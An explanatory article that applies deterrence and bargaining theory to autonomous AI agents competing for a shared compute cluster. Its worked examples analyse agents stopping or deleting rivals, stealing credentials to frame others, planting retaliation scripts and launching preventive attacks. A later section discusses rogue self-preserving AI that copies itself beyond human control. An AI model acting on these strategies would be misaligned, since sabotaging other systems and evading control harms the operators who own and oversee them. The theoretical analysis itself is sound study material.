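# Deterrence and conflict between autonomous AI agents with competing objectives

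## Deterrence, coercion and conflict: the basic ideas

An autonomous AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. When two such agents share a computer system and cannot both reach their goals, each may gain by disabling the other but may hold back because the attempt could fail or bring retaliation. Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory during and after the Cold War, while studying war between states.

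In an invented case, a research institute owns a cluster of 100 processors. One evening a staff member tells agent A to transcribe an archive of recordings by morning, and a colleague tells agent B to run a batch of climate simulations by morning. Either job would occupy all the processors all night, so the agents cannot both finish. Partial results still have value, and transcribing half the recordings is worth half as much as transcribing the whole archive. Both agents have permission to start and stop programs on the cluster.

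A's specified objective (the goal given by its designer, reward function or instructions) does not mention B, but B is still A's rival because A cannot use the processors that B holds. An attack is an action one agent takes to reduce the other's ability to act, such as by stopping its programs, deleting its files, revoking its login credentials or rewriting its instructions. Taking free processors before the other agent does is not an attack, though it may well start a conflict. The stronger agent is the one more likely to win a fight. Its advantage may come from computing power or the number of copies it can run, but administrator rights over the machine can outweigh both, and an agent with good backups may return soon after its rival deletes it. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict in an experiment with three coding agents, which is discussed later with shared computer systems.

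Words such as "expect" and "threaten" do not imply here that agents have feelings. An agent expects retaliation if its choice depends on an estimate of how likely retaliation is.

### Taking and threatening

B can get A's processors by stopping A's programs and using the machines itself, or by making A hand them over. The economist Thomas Schelling called the first brute force and the second coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force has to be used, and has to overcome the opponent's strength, while coercion depends on what the opponent wants and fears, and works best when the coercer can threaten damage without having to inflict it. Schelling illustrated the shift from brute force to coercion with two strategies attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career he is said to have killed the people he defeated so that they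 could not endanger him, and later to have driven captives ahead of his army so that a town's resistance would harm them first.

Force can exclude, expel or destroy, but it cannot obtain anything that needs the other side's cooperation. For example, if B wants a password that only A holds, B cannot get it by shutting A down.

Coercion can achieve more, but it also requires more. The target has to know what the coercer wants and believe that giving way will end the harm. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because there must be something the target can do that it would prefer to suffering the threatened damage and that the coercer would prefer to inflicting it. The target must also be able to respond to threats. A driver may force his way through an intersection by threatening a collision, but as Schelling remarked, the tactic is useless against an unmanned vehicle. Many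 programs are equally unresponsive. A scheduled script that restarts itself every five minutes takes no account of what B might do to it, so B can block it but cannot coerce it. An AI agent can respond to a threat only if it registers the threat, connects it with its own conduct, and has a specified objective that the threatened loss would set back.

Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence keeps another agent from acting by making it expect to fail or to lose more than it gains. Compellence uses threats or limited harm to make another agent do something or give something up. Schelling, who coined the term "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, wrote that the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. If I park my car across your path, you decide whether we collide. To make you clear the road, I have to drive at you so fast that I can no longer stop and only you can prevent the crash,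 which is harder to arrange and more dangerous for me.

On the cluster, A practises deterrence if it lets B know that it will stop B's programs should B ever stop one of A's. A then waits, and if the threat works, nothing happens. If B already holds 60 processors and A wants to compel it to give up 20, A has to act first, perhaps by stopping one of B's programs every ten minutes until B complies. A needs to set a deadline, since B can put off a demand without one for ever. It also has to make clear how much it wants, whereas a deterrent threat only tells B to stay where it is. And A must be able to keep up whatever it does to B. A deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because it is never carried out if it succeeds. A compellent threat often becomes believable only once the harm has started.

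Deterrence and compellence both need an assurance alongside the threat. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side believes that standing still is safe. Schelling thought this assurance easier to give in deterrence, because each day without an attack confirms it. In compellence, the target has to trust that the first concession will not bring a second demand. He also warned against pressing the distinction too far, since making a rival stop something it has already begun is much like compellence, and the two can become hard to tell apart once fighting is under way.

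### Denial and punishment

A can deter B in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades B that an attack would fail, and deterrence by punishment persuades B that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from attacking. The terms go back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wrote about them in 1959 with the defence of Western Europe in mind. Denial then meant, roughly, armies able to hold territory, and punishment meant nuclear weapons. But the distinction does not depend on the weapon. On the cluster, A uses denial when it restricts who may stop its programs and keeps copies of its work elsewhere, and punishment when it stands ready to wreck B's simulations in return.

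Snyder separated both from defence. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* explains that deterrence works on the opponent's intentions and defence on the opponent's capability to do harm. A's access restrictions protect it even if B doesn't know about them, but they deter B only if it does. Snyder held that denial and punishment had no absolutely sharp line between them. For example, a software lock that stops an intruder and reports it to staff both denies access and exposes the intruder to punishment.

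The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a successful attack would gain B 40 extra processors, that it has an even chance of success, and that attempting it uses resources worth 5 processors whatever happens. The attack is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 and leaving A alone is worth 0, so B attacks. If A tightens its access controls until the chance of success is 0.1, the attack is worth 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1, and B is deterred by denial. If A instead leaves its controls as they are but makes B expect, with probability 0.5, a retaliation that would lose it the equivalent of 40 processors, the attack is worth 15 − 0.5 × 40 = −5, and B is deterred by punishment. According to Schaub (2009), a threat deters when it brings the expected value of defiance below that of compliance, which denial does by reducing the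 benefits of defiance and punishment by raising its costs.

Punishment and denial are seldom interchangeable in practice, although the example makes them look that way. According to Yamashita's account of Snyder, a threat of punishment usually involves more damage than a threat of denial, but the deterrer is less likely to carry it out because doing so may invite damage in return. The attacker also finds the damage harder to estimate. In the example, the result depends on the 0.5 probability of retaliation. If B puts it at 0.3, the attack is worth 15 − 12 = 3 and deterrence fails, even though A's power to hurt B has not changed.

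### The odds in a fight

So far the chance of success has been a number out of the air. A common way to derive it from the strength of the two sides is the ratio rule. If A brings strength a to the fight and B brings strength b, then A wins with probability

p = a/(a + b)

and B wins with probability 1 − p. Suppose that A can devote three copies of itself to the struggle and B only one, all equally capable. Then a = 3, b = 1, and A wins with probability 3/4.

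Only relative strength counts under this rule, so the odds don't change if both sides double their copies. Each extra copy also adds less than the one before. If B runs one copy, A's second copy raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.67 and its third raises it to 0.75, but no number of copies brings it to 1. The rule suits a contest made up of many small trials, such as two agents hunting for flaws in each other's software, but not one where a single advantage decides the outcome. If A holds administrator rights and B does not, B's chance may be close to zero however many copies it runs. The rule is a modelling assumption, and some later results depend on it.

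Expected utility is enough to judge a single choice against fixed odds. When each side's best choice depends on the other's, we also need the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither side would do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two agents each get 50 processors' worth of work done if they leave each other in peace. An agent that attacks an unsuspecting rival ends up with 45, after its losses from the attack, and leaves the rival with 10. If both attack, each gets 25. Peace is an equilibrium because attacking would reduce an agent's payoff from 50 to 45. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects to be attacked gets 25 by fighting and only 10 by doing nothing. The same payoffs can therefore lead to peace or conflict, depending on what each agent expects the other to do.

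### Why fighting is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that conflicting goals and a fair chance of victory are not sufficient reason for a fight. Fighting uses up resources, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and keep those resources. To explain a war between rational opponents, we therefore have to show what kept them from such an agreement, and not just that war was better for one of them than doing nothing.

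Let the prize be worth 1, and let x be A's share, so that B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, both greater than zero.

- Fighting is worth p − c_A to A, so A prefers any settlement with x > p − c_A.
- Fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B prefers any settlement with 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x < p + c_B.

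Every x between p − c_A and p + c_B is therefore better for both than fighting. This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the fight, and since both costs are positive the range is never empty. (Where one end falls below 0 or above 1, the range simply stops there.)

With p = 3/4 from the ratio rule and costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.65 to A and 0.15 to B. Both do better than fighting under any division that gives A more than 65 but fewer than 85 processors. A split of 75 to 25, for example, leaves each 10 processors better off. In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100, and either can force a fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each. Both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

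If A is stronger, the range in this model moves in A's favour and B's reasonable course is to accept the smaller share, so greater strength does not by itself cause a fight. The lack of an authority to stop them also explains little. If no staff are watching the cluster overnight, the agents are free to fight, but they can also divide the processors and avoid the losses from fighting.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so neither would prefer an even chance of winning everything to a sure half. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. He thought none of these assumptions particularly strong for states. The model also assumes that neither side values fighting for its own sake. An AI agent would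 violate that assumption if its specified objective rewarded harm to its rival.

Fighting can have much lower costs for software than for armies, which leaves less room for a settlement. In Fearon's formulation, c_A and c_B measure these costs relative to what is at stake. An army loses soldiers, whereas a program that stops another program may use only a fraction of a second of computing time. If each agent's cost in the cluster example falls from 0.1 to 0.005, the range of possible settlements shrinks from 20 processors to one, running from 74.5 to 75.5. A settlement still exists, but a small misjudgement of the odds is enough for the agents to miss it.

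### Why agreement still fails

Such misjudgements arise from private information, the first of three standard reasons why rational opponents fight anyway. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose B has found an administrator password that A does not know about. A counts copies, puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and will not take less than 65 processors. B, with the password, puts its own chance at 0.6 and will not take less than 50. Together they demand at least 115 processors, but there are only 100. More generally, if A expects to win with probability p and B expects to win with probability r, no settlement can satisfy both when p + r exceeds 1 + c_A + c_B.

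Fearon argued that a lack of information cannot explain a fight unless one also explains why the sides do not share it, and his explanation was that they have an incentive to misrepresent it. If B tells A that it has a password, A has no reason to believe the claim, because an agent without one would gain by saying the same thing. B could prove it by using the password, but A would then change it and B would lose its advantage. Fearon set aside disagreements between parties who have the same information but reason differently, because strictly rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. He called that bounded rationality and thought it an entirely plausible cause of war. There is no obvious reason to rule it out for AI agents, which may come from different developers and may read the same logs differently.

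The second reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself. Suppose that A and B agree at midnight to split the cluster 75 to 25, and both know that A will receive administrator rights at two o'clock. A could then take the remaining 25 processors at almost no risk. To avoid a fight at midnight, A would promise not to take them, but nothing would hold it to that promise at two, so B may do better to fight before then. Fearon argued that preventive war comes from this inability to make binding promises, and that a rival's growing power is not enough to cause it. Some programs may be able to bind themselves in ways that states cannot, by making commitments conditional on what the other side does. The discussion of credible threats covers these commitments.

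The third reason is that the stakes may be indivisible. If only a few outcomes are possible, they may all fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon's example was a dispute over which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He found this explanation logically sound but less convincing than the other two, because opponents can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on another issue. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts. He thought that when states treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is generally domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

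For AI agents, stakes may be indivisible because of the specified objective. Processors can be divided, but suppose that the institute's staff had asked for complete results or none, so that a half-finished job was worthless. A 75 to 25 split would then leave both agents with nothing. They could still draw lots, with a 75 per cent chance for A. The draw would be worth 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, better for each than the 0.65 and 0.15 they could expect from a fight. But the loser of the draw would hold nothing and could still expect 0.65 (if A) or 0.15 (if B) from a fight, so it would have reason to break the agreement. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) went further than Fearon and concluded that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation and should count as commitment problems. The lottery example supports this conclusion, since the agents have a fair way to settle the matter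 but no means of holding the loser to it.

### Three motives for attack

An agent may attack for any of three motives. In a removal attack, it gains because its rival can no longer act, as when B shuts A down and takes over the idle processors. In a leverage attack, the rival survives and the attacker gains from its concessions, as when B stops ten of A's programs to show what will follow unless A gives up half the cluster. The third motive is fear. An agent makes a pre-emptive attack because it expects its rival to strike first, or a preventive attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger.

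Removal is brute force in Schelling's sense, and leverage is coercion. Fear can make a deterrent threat backfire, because a rival that believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike soon. Real attacks can mix all three motives. If B stops half of A's programs, B frees processors, gives A a reason to negotiate, and leaves A less able to hit back. The cluster's logs would look the same whatever B's motive. Schelling made the same observation about the German offensive at Verdun in 1916, which could have been meant to destroy French soldiers as a military obstacle or to make their loss unbearable to France. B's response to an offer would separate the motives. An attack made purely for leverage should end once A concedes enough, while one made purely for removal would go on unless A could offer B something worth more than A's removal.

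## How a threat prevents an attack, and when it is believed

### The attacker's calculation

When B considers attacking A, five quantities matter. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds, and G what success would gain B over the status quo, meaning what B would have if it left A alone. Let c be the cost of trying, q the chance that A retaliates, and D the damage that retaliation would do to B. B attacks if

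pG − qD − c > 0.

In the earlier example G was 40 processors, p was 0.5 and c was 5, so with no prospect of retaliation B could expect a net gain of 15 processors from attacking. Denial lowers p. If q is zero, A must bring p down to c/G, which is 0.125, to eliminate that gain. Punishment raises the product qD, which must reach 15 to have the same effect. If B would lose 40 processors to retaliation, a 37.5 per cent chance of it is enough. If B would lose 100, a 15 per cent chance is enough, and if B would lose only 15, it must be certain of retaliation.

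A can also combine denial with punishment. If better access controls cut p to 0.3, the attack is worth 7 before any punishment, and retaliation that inflicts a loss of 40 deters B at a probability of 0.175. Cutting p by 0.1 lowers the attack's value by 0.1 × G, and raising q by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 × D, so denial is most effective when the prize is large.

B may become harder to deter even if A's threat is unchanged, because G depends on the status quo. The earlier threat of retaliation, a loss of 40 with probability 0.5, made the attack worth −5 to B. If B then learns that it will lose 20 of its processors to A by morning unless it attacks and wins, G rises to 60. The attack is now worth 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, so B attacks.

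The probability q depends on four steps. A has to notice the attack, work out that B was responsible, still be able to strike back, and choose to do so. Suppose the chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Then q is their product, 0.324, which is below the 0.375 that A needs, so B attacks even though no single step looks especially weak. The third chance can be much lower when the attack itself destroys A's means of retaliation, as a removal attack can.

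### Why a threat may be empty

Suppose B has stopped A's programs during the night. A could corrupt B's simulations in return, but doing so would use up 10 processors' worth of work and recover nothing. If A's specified objective is only to finish the transcription, A does better by not retaliating. B can work this out before it attacks, so q is zero whatever A has announced. A threat is credible if its target believes the maker will carry it out when defied, and B has no reason to believe A will.

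The ordinary definition of equilibrium does not rule out empty threats. If B believes A's threat and holds back, A never has to carry it out, and neither agent would do better by changing its own plan alone. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each agent's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach. A's plan fails this test because, once B has attacked, A would do better not to carry out the threat.

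Let k be what A loses by carrying out the threat, b what A gains by carrying it out, and f what A loses by backing down. A will retaliate if b + f > k. In the example, b and f are both zero and k is 10. A can make the threat credible by raising b or f, or by giving up its ability to back down.

Sometimes b is large without any special effort. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) lists several ways retaliation can benefit the retaliator. It may disrupt an attack still under way, discourage later ones, or satisfy a taste for vengeance. On the cluster, stopping B's programs might free the processors B just seized, and A would then retaliate for its own immediate benefit.

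### Reputation, automatic response and commitment

Reputation raises b because retaliating tonight can make later attacks less likely. Suppose another attack tomorrow would destroy 40 of A's processors, and retaliating would reduce the chance of that attack from 0.6 to 0.2. Retaliation then saves A 16 processors on average and uses up 10. If both agents know that the institute will shut the cluster down in the morning, A gains nothing by looking tough, because there will be no later attacks to prevent. Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past firmness affects whether others believe its threats.

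For software, part of the difficulty is identity. B has no record of an agent's past conduct to consult if staff start that agent from scratch every evening under a new name. But if B knows that A is one of a thousand copies of the same program, one copy's conduct is evidence about all of them, at least until the developer updates the program.

An agent can make its retaliation automatic, so that no agent has to decide after an attack whether retaliating is still worthwhile. For example, A could install a script that corrupts B's results whenever A stops sending a regular signal. The script would run if B stopped A, but it would also run if a faulty disk made A crash. B would then lose its work despite having done nothing, and might retaliate. To deter B, A must also tell it about the script, and B then knows what to disable first. States have considered a similar arrangement called pre-delegation,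 which authorizes commanders to retaliate against a cyberattack without seeking civilian approval.

A binding commitment leaves A with a choice but penalizes backing down. Suppose A deposits 15 processors' worth of computing time with the cluster's scheduler, which will confiscate it if B attacks and A does not retaliate. A would then lose 15 by backing down but only 10 by retaliating, so B should believe the threat. The commitment must be conditional, because a threat deters B only if B is safe when it does not attack. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining, in which he argued that a player must commit to a conditional choice.

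Even a threat that A is certain to carry out fails if B thinks A is bluffing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, considers this possibility in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Two agents may start with different assumptions about how often threats are genuine, perhaps because their developers trained them against different opponents, and they may have too little evidence about each other to resolve those differences.

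### Programs that read each other

A program may be able to make a threat believable by showing its source code to its rival. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, an equilibrium in which each player's choice is the program it submits.

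The earlier game of peace and mutual attack becomes a prisoner's dilemma if an agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets 60 instead of 45. Each agent still gets 50 if both stay peaceful, 25 if both attack and 10 if only its rival attacks. Attacking is now better whatever the rival does, since 60 beats 50 and 25 beats 10. Both agents therefore attack and get 25, although both would prefer peace.

Now suppose each agent can submit a program that stays peaceful if the other's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. If both submit it, each gets 50. If one submits anything else, the other attacks and the first gets at most 25, so neither has a reason to switch. The threat is credible because the attack is already written into the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses this program under the name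 CliqueBot.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, which attack each other although they follow the same rule. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that its opponent will stay peaceful towards it. If it finds one, it stays peaceful, and otherwise it attacks. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

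When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. The way out uses a theorem of mathematical logic:

- Let P be the statement that DupocBot stays peaceful towards its copy.
- If a short enough proof of P exists, DupocBot finds it and stays peaceful, which makes P true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional.
- Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
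- A proof of P therefore exists, both copies find it, and both stay peaceful.

Real programs can search only proofs of limited length, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which the 2016 paper provides. The length limit must also be large enough for the argument to work.

In practice, programs have had trouble using this information. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament could read each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. Language models may be better at analysing code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had them write the competing programs and reports that they developed ways to parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

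Real AI agents are harder to read than such programs, however. A language-model agent may consist of a short script that calls a model with billions of numerical parameters, and reading the script reveals little about what the model will do. B would also need to know that A is running the code B has read, and that A has no second copy following other rules. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied partial transparency, in which each program receives only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed an equilibrium to sustain more cooperation.

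Even full transparency does not determine the terms of peace. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a "folk theorem" for program games, under which suitable programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. On the cluster, where fighting is worth 65 processors to A and 15 to B, one pair of programs could enforce a split of 66 for A and 34 for B, which B would prefer, and another a split of 84 for A and 16 for B, which A would prefer. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

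### How commitments collide

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) gives a general account of this problem. In the model, two agents dispute a resource, and each commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf. The model divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when both know which program the other has chosen.

Before T, an agent can commit to constraints on its program, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, for instance by developing better ways to bind itself. After T, the programs output each agent's demand and its fallback, which is what it will do if bargaining fails. The agents reach an agreement if their demands are compatible; otherwise, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

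DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. These assumptions remove two of the reasons Fearon gave for war between rational opponents. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers, and it leaves out reputation because only two agents interact. Conflict can still occur because the agents may commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

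B could avoid that by reading A's program before choosing its own. But in a follow-up essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni points out that A has an incentive to demand more from a rival that looks first, since such a rival is likely to adapt. Suppose A's program demands 84 of the 100 processors if B has looked. B then gets 16, one more than it would get from fighting. If B instead commits blindly to a demand for 30, it gets 30 if A's demand is compatible and 15 if they fight. If the demands are compatible with probability m, committing blindly gives B 15 + 15m processors on average, which exceeds 16 whenever m is above 1/15. B has less reason to commit blindly if A demands less from rivals that look. If A's program left such a rival 22 processors, for example, m would have to exceed 7/15.

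A faces the same choice and may commit blindly to a demand for 80. The demands add up to 110, so the agents fight and end with 65 and 15. Each may have chosen sensibly given what it believed, yet the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium (the equilibrium defined earlier). A would have done better to ask for 70 given B's demand for 30, and B would have done better to ask for 20 given A's demand for 80. Agents can be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium only if their beliefs about each other are right, and here each has a reason to stay uninformed until it has committed.

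B might commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever it conflicts with A's, but this gives A an incentive to demand more from such programs. The agents might also hope to reach compatible demands without communicating, by reasoning similarly enough. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a general theory of rational choice is not enough, because agents can still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they consider relevant.

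Game theorists have shown that under certain conditions rational players learn to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with higher stakes. This is more persuasive for a single large conflict than for two agents that meet on the same cluster every night and can see what happened the night before. The argument is theoretical and explains only why capable agents might fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni does not claim that such failure is inevitable or rational.

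The Center on Long-Term Risk says that training agents separately makes the problem worse, because they may learn different standards for an acceptable offer. It compares this with experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. One group may be insulted by an offer that another considers generous. The comparison is only suggestive, since AI systems do not grow up as people do.

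Conditional commitments can also limit the damage. In a safe Pareto improvement, the agents commit to replacing their usual way of playing a game with one that is certain to leave both at least as well off. For example, if their demands clash, they can accept the lottery described earlier, which gives A the whole prize with the probability that it would have won the fight. A program that binds both agents in advance holds the loser to the result, which the lottery alone could not do. The agents still have to agree on the odds. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who may hold mistaken beliefs about each other's programs.

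### Not knowing who attacked

A threat to punish B is of little use if A cannot tell that B was the attacker. The q that matters for deterrence is how much attacking raises B's chance of being punished. Missed attacks lower q, and so does retaliation for attacks B did not make. Suppose A sometimes blames B for crashes it did not cause, so that B faces a 0.5 chance of retaliation if it attacks and a 0.2 chance if it does nothing. Attacking then raises B's risk by only 0.3, which was too little to deter it in the earlier example.

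Baliga and colleagues built a model with several possible attackers and one defender. After each possible attack, the defender sees an imperfect signal, so it can miss an attack, detect one that did not happen, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains from punishing the guilty and loses from punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sufficiently sure of an attacker's guilt.

Their main finding is that one attacker can make it safer for another to attack, because the victim becomes less sure whom to blame. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the cluster, and A retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. If A cannot tell B from C in the logs but B attacks four times as often as C, A is 80 per cent sure that B is to blame and retaliates against it. If C then starts attacking as often as B, A's confidence falls to 50 per cent and it retaliates against neither.

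An attacker may also frame another. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers are most likely to imitate a rival that already attacks often or whose attacks are easy to recognise, since the defender will readily blame that rival. Honest mistakes by defenders can be just as serious. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

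Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, a suspicious trace appears after three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, the single attacker strikes with probability 1/4, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of suspicious traces. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. A trace without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender retaliates after only a third of such traces. The attacker then strikes with probability 1/3, up from 1/4.

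In the model, by contrast, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute to a perpetrator. Committing in advance to a policy of retaliation makes every attacker strike less often. But the best policy may be to retaliate less after especially ambiguous signals, so an automatic response should not be triggered by every suspicion. The model assumes that the defender would want to punish a known attacker, so it does not address whether the threat to retaliate is credible.

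Computer systems could make attribution easier than it is between states, because the institute could give each agent its own credentials and record every command in a log that no agent can alter. But an agent that steals C's credentials would appear in that log as C. Elsewhere, advanced AI may make attribution harder. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warns of cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very difficult to trace, and of AI-generated disinformation that hides the perpetrator.

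### Can a rogue AI be deterred?

Generous and colleagues also doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI system outside human control. Deterrence needs an adversary that responds to threats, and they think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have incentives to do so. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may stop working once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power. In some places they say only that deterrence "might not make sense" in this case, while elsewhere they state without qualification that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce such an AI.

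The claim may mean that the AI has nothing to lose, so D is zero. That is hard to reconcile with calling the AI self-preserving, since a self-preserving system would lose something by being shut down. Even an agent that is not self-preserving is worse off if retaliation takes away computing time it needs to pursue its specified objective, whatever that objective is. This remains true if the agent escapes human control.

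The claim is stronger if it is about whether the deterrer can reach the system. A system with copies on 1,000 machines loses one per cent of its capacity if a government destroys ten of them, and a government that cannot find the machines cannot destroy any. Both D and q would then be small, and the prize might outweigh them. But this argument is about what the deterrer can do, so it would apply equally to a well-hidden human organisation. Another AI agent with access to the same networks might reach copies that a government could not.

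Denial could still work where punishment fails. If the system estimates that an attack on a protected network has little chance of success and would reveal where its copies are running, then p is low, c is high, and the system has reason not to attack. Denial requires only that the system can estimate the consequences of its actions, so it could work even on a system that does not care about laws or money.

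A threat can fail even against an agent that has something to lose, because D counts only the additional loss an attack would bring. If an AI expects its operators to delete it whether or not it attacks, threatening deletion adds nothing to D. To deter it, the operators would need to offer it a future it preferred to attacking, and it would have to believe them. Some objectives make such an offer difficult because they leave an agent little to lose.

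Generous and colleagues cite research on AI systems' abilities to deceive people, persuade them and potentially copy themselves. Those abilities could affect whether anyone can find and punish a rogue system, but they are not evidence about how it would respond to a threat it believed. The claim that existing methods of punishment might fail against such a system is therefore much better supported than the claim that no threat could deter it.

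## Attacks meant to remove a rival

Punishment is a weak deterrent against a removal attack because a successful attack leaves the victim unable to punish anyone. Whether an agent wants to remove a rival depends on what it would gain, most obviously the rival's share. If B permanently deletes A, B has all 100 processors to itself.

An agent that removes a rival also no longer has to defend itself against that rival. Fearon's bargaining model assumes that peace uses no resources, but an agent that shares a cluster with a dangerous rival may have to use processors for backups and for monitoring logs. Suppose A and B are equally strong and will share a cluster of 100 processors for five nights, so 500 processor-nights are at stake. If they fight on the first night, each loses 20 processor-nights and the winner gets the whole cluster, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20 = 230 to each agent. An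 even split is worth 250, so they settle. But if each must use 5 processors a night for defence while the other survives, the split is worth only 250 − 25 = 225, and both do better by fighting. No other division would help, because peace now wastes 50 processor-nights in total and a fight wastes 40. The agents could agree to drop their defences, but either could then break the agreement and attack an unguarded rival.

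Whether the agents fight depends on how many nights lie ahead. Over three nights, peace with defences is worth 135 to each agent and fighting is worth 130, so they would settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue along similar lines that two sides can fight even when neither is mistaken about anything. If an advantage over an opponent today leads to an advantage tomorrow, the rewards of war compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. These rewards could compound quickly for software, since an agent that wins the cluster tonight can run more copies of itself tomorrow.

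An agent may also have reason enough to attack a rival that is not yet a threat, because removing it prevents it from becoming one.

### Attacking before the rival grows

In the five-night example, A and B would settle for 250 each if defences used no resources. If staff are going to give B extra copies from the second night, making it four times as strong as A, A's chance of winning a fight will drop from 1/2 to 1/5 under the ratio rule.

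- If A fights on the first night, it can still expect 230.
- From the second night 400 units remain. A fight over them is worth 0.2 × 400 − 20 = 60 to A and 0.8 × 400 − 20 = 300 to B, so any later settlement gives A between 60 and 100. If they share the savings from not fighting equally, A gets 80.
- The most B can offer on the first night is the whole cluster, which is 100.

If A waits, it can therefore expect at most 100 now and about 80 later. Even the best settlement would bring A only 200 in total, so A attacks. The attack is preventive. B has done nothing to provoke it and is currently no stronger than A.

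Both agents could do better than the 230 each can expect from a fight if B let A have the whole cluster on the first night and promised it 35 processors on each night after that. A would end with 240 and B with 260. But the commitment problem arises again, because on the second night B could expect 300 from fighting and only 260 from keeping its promise. A can work this out in advance, so it does not believe the promise, whether or not B means to keep it when making it.

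A could believe B's promise if B's program could bind itself in a way A could check, and if the commitment also covered the new copies, which are the source of the danger. A and B could instead bargain over B's growth. If B accepted only enough new copies to become one and a half times as strong as A, A could count on at least 140 from the later nights and would settle for 90 processors on the first.

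The speed of a shift in the balance matters as well as its size. Suppose that A's chance of winning still ends at 0.2 but falls by 0.1 a night, from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and then stays there. B can now prevent an attack by giving A 90, 70, 50, 20 and 0 processors on successive nights. At the start of each night, the processors A will still receive are worth exactly as much to it as a fight, so A never gains by attacking, and B does better than it would by fighting. If the whole shift comes at once, B would have to give A at least 130 processors on the first night, but the cluster has only 100.

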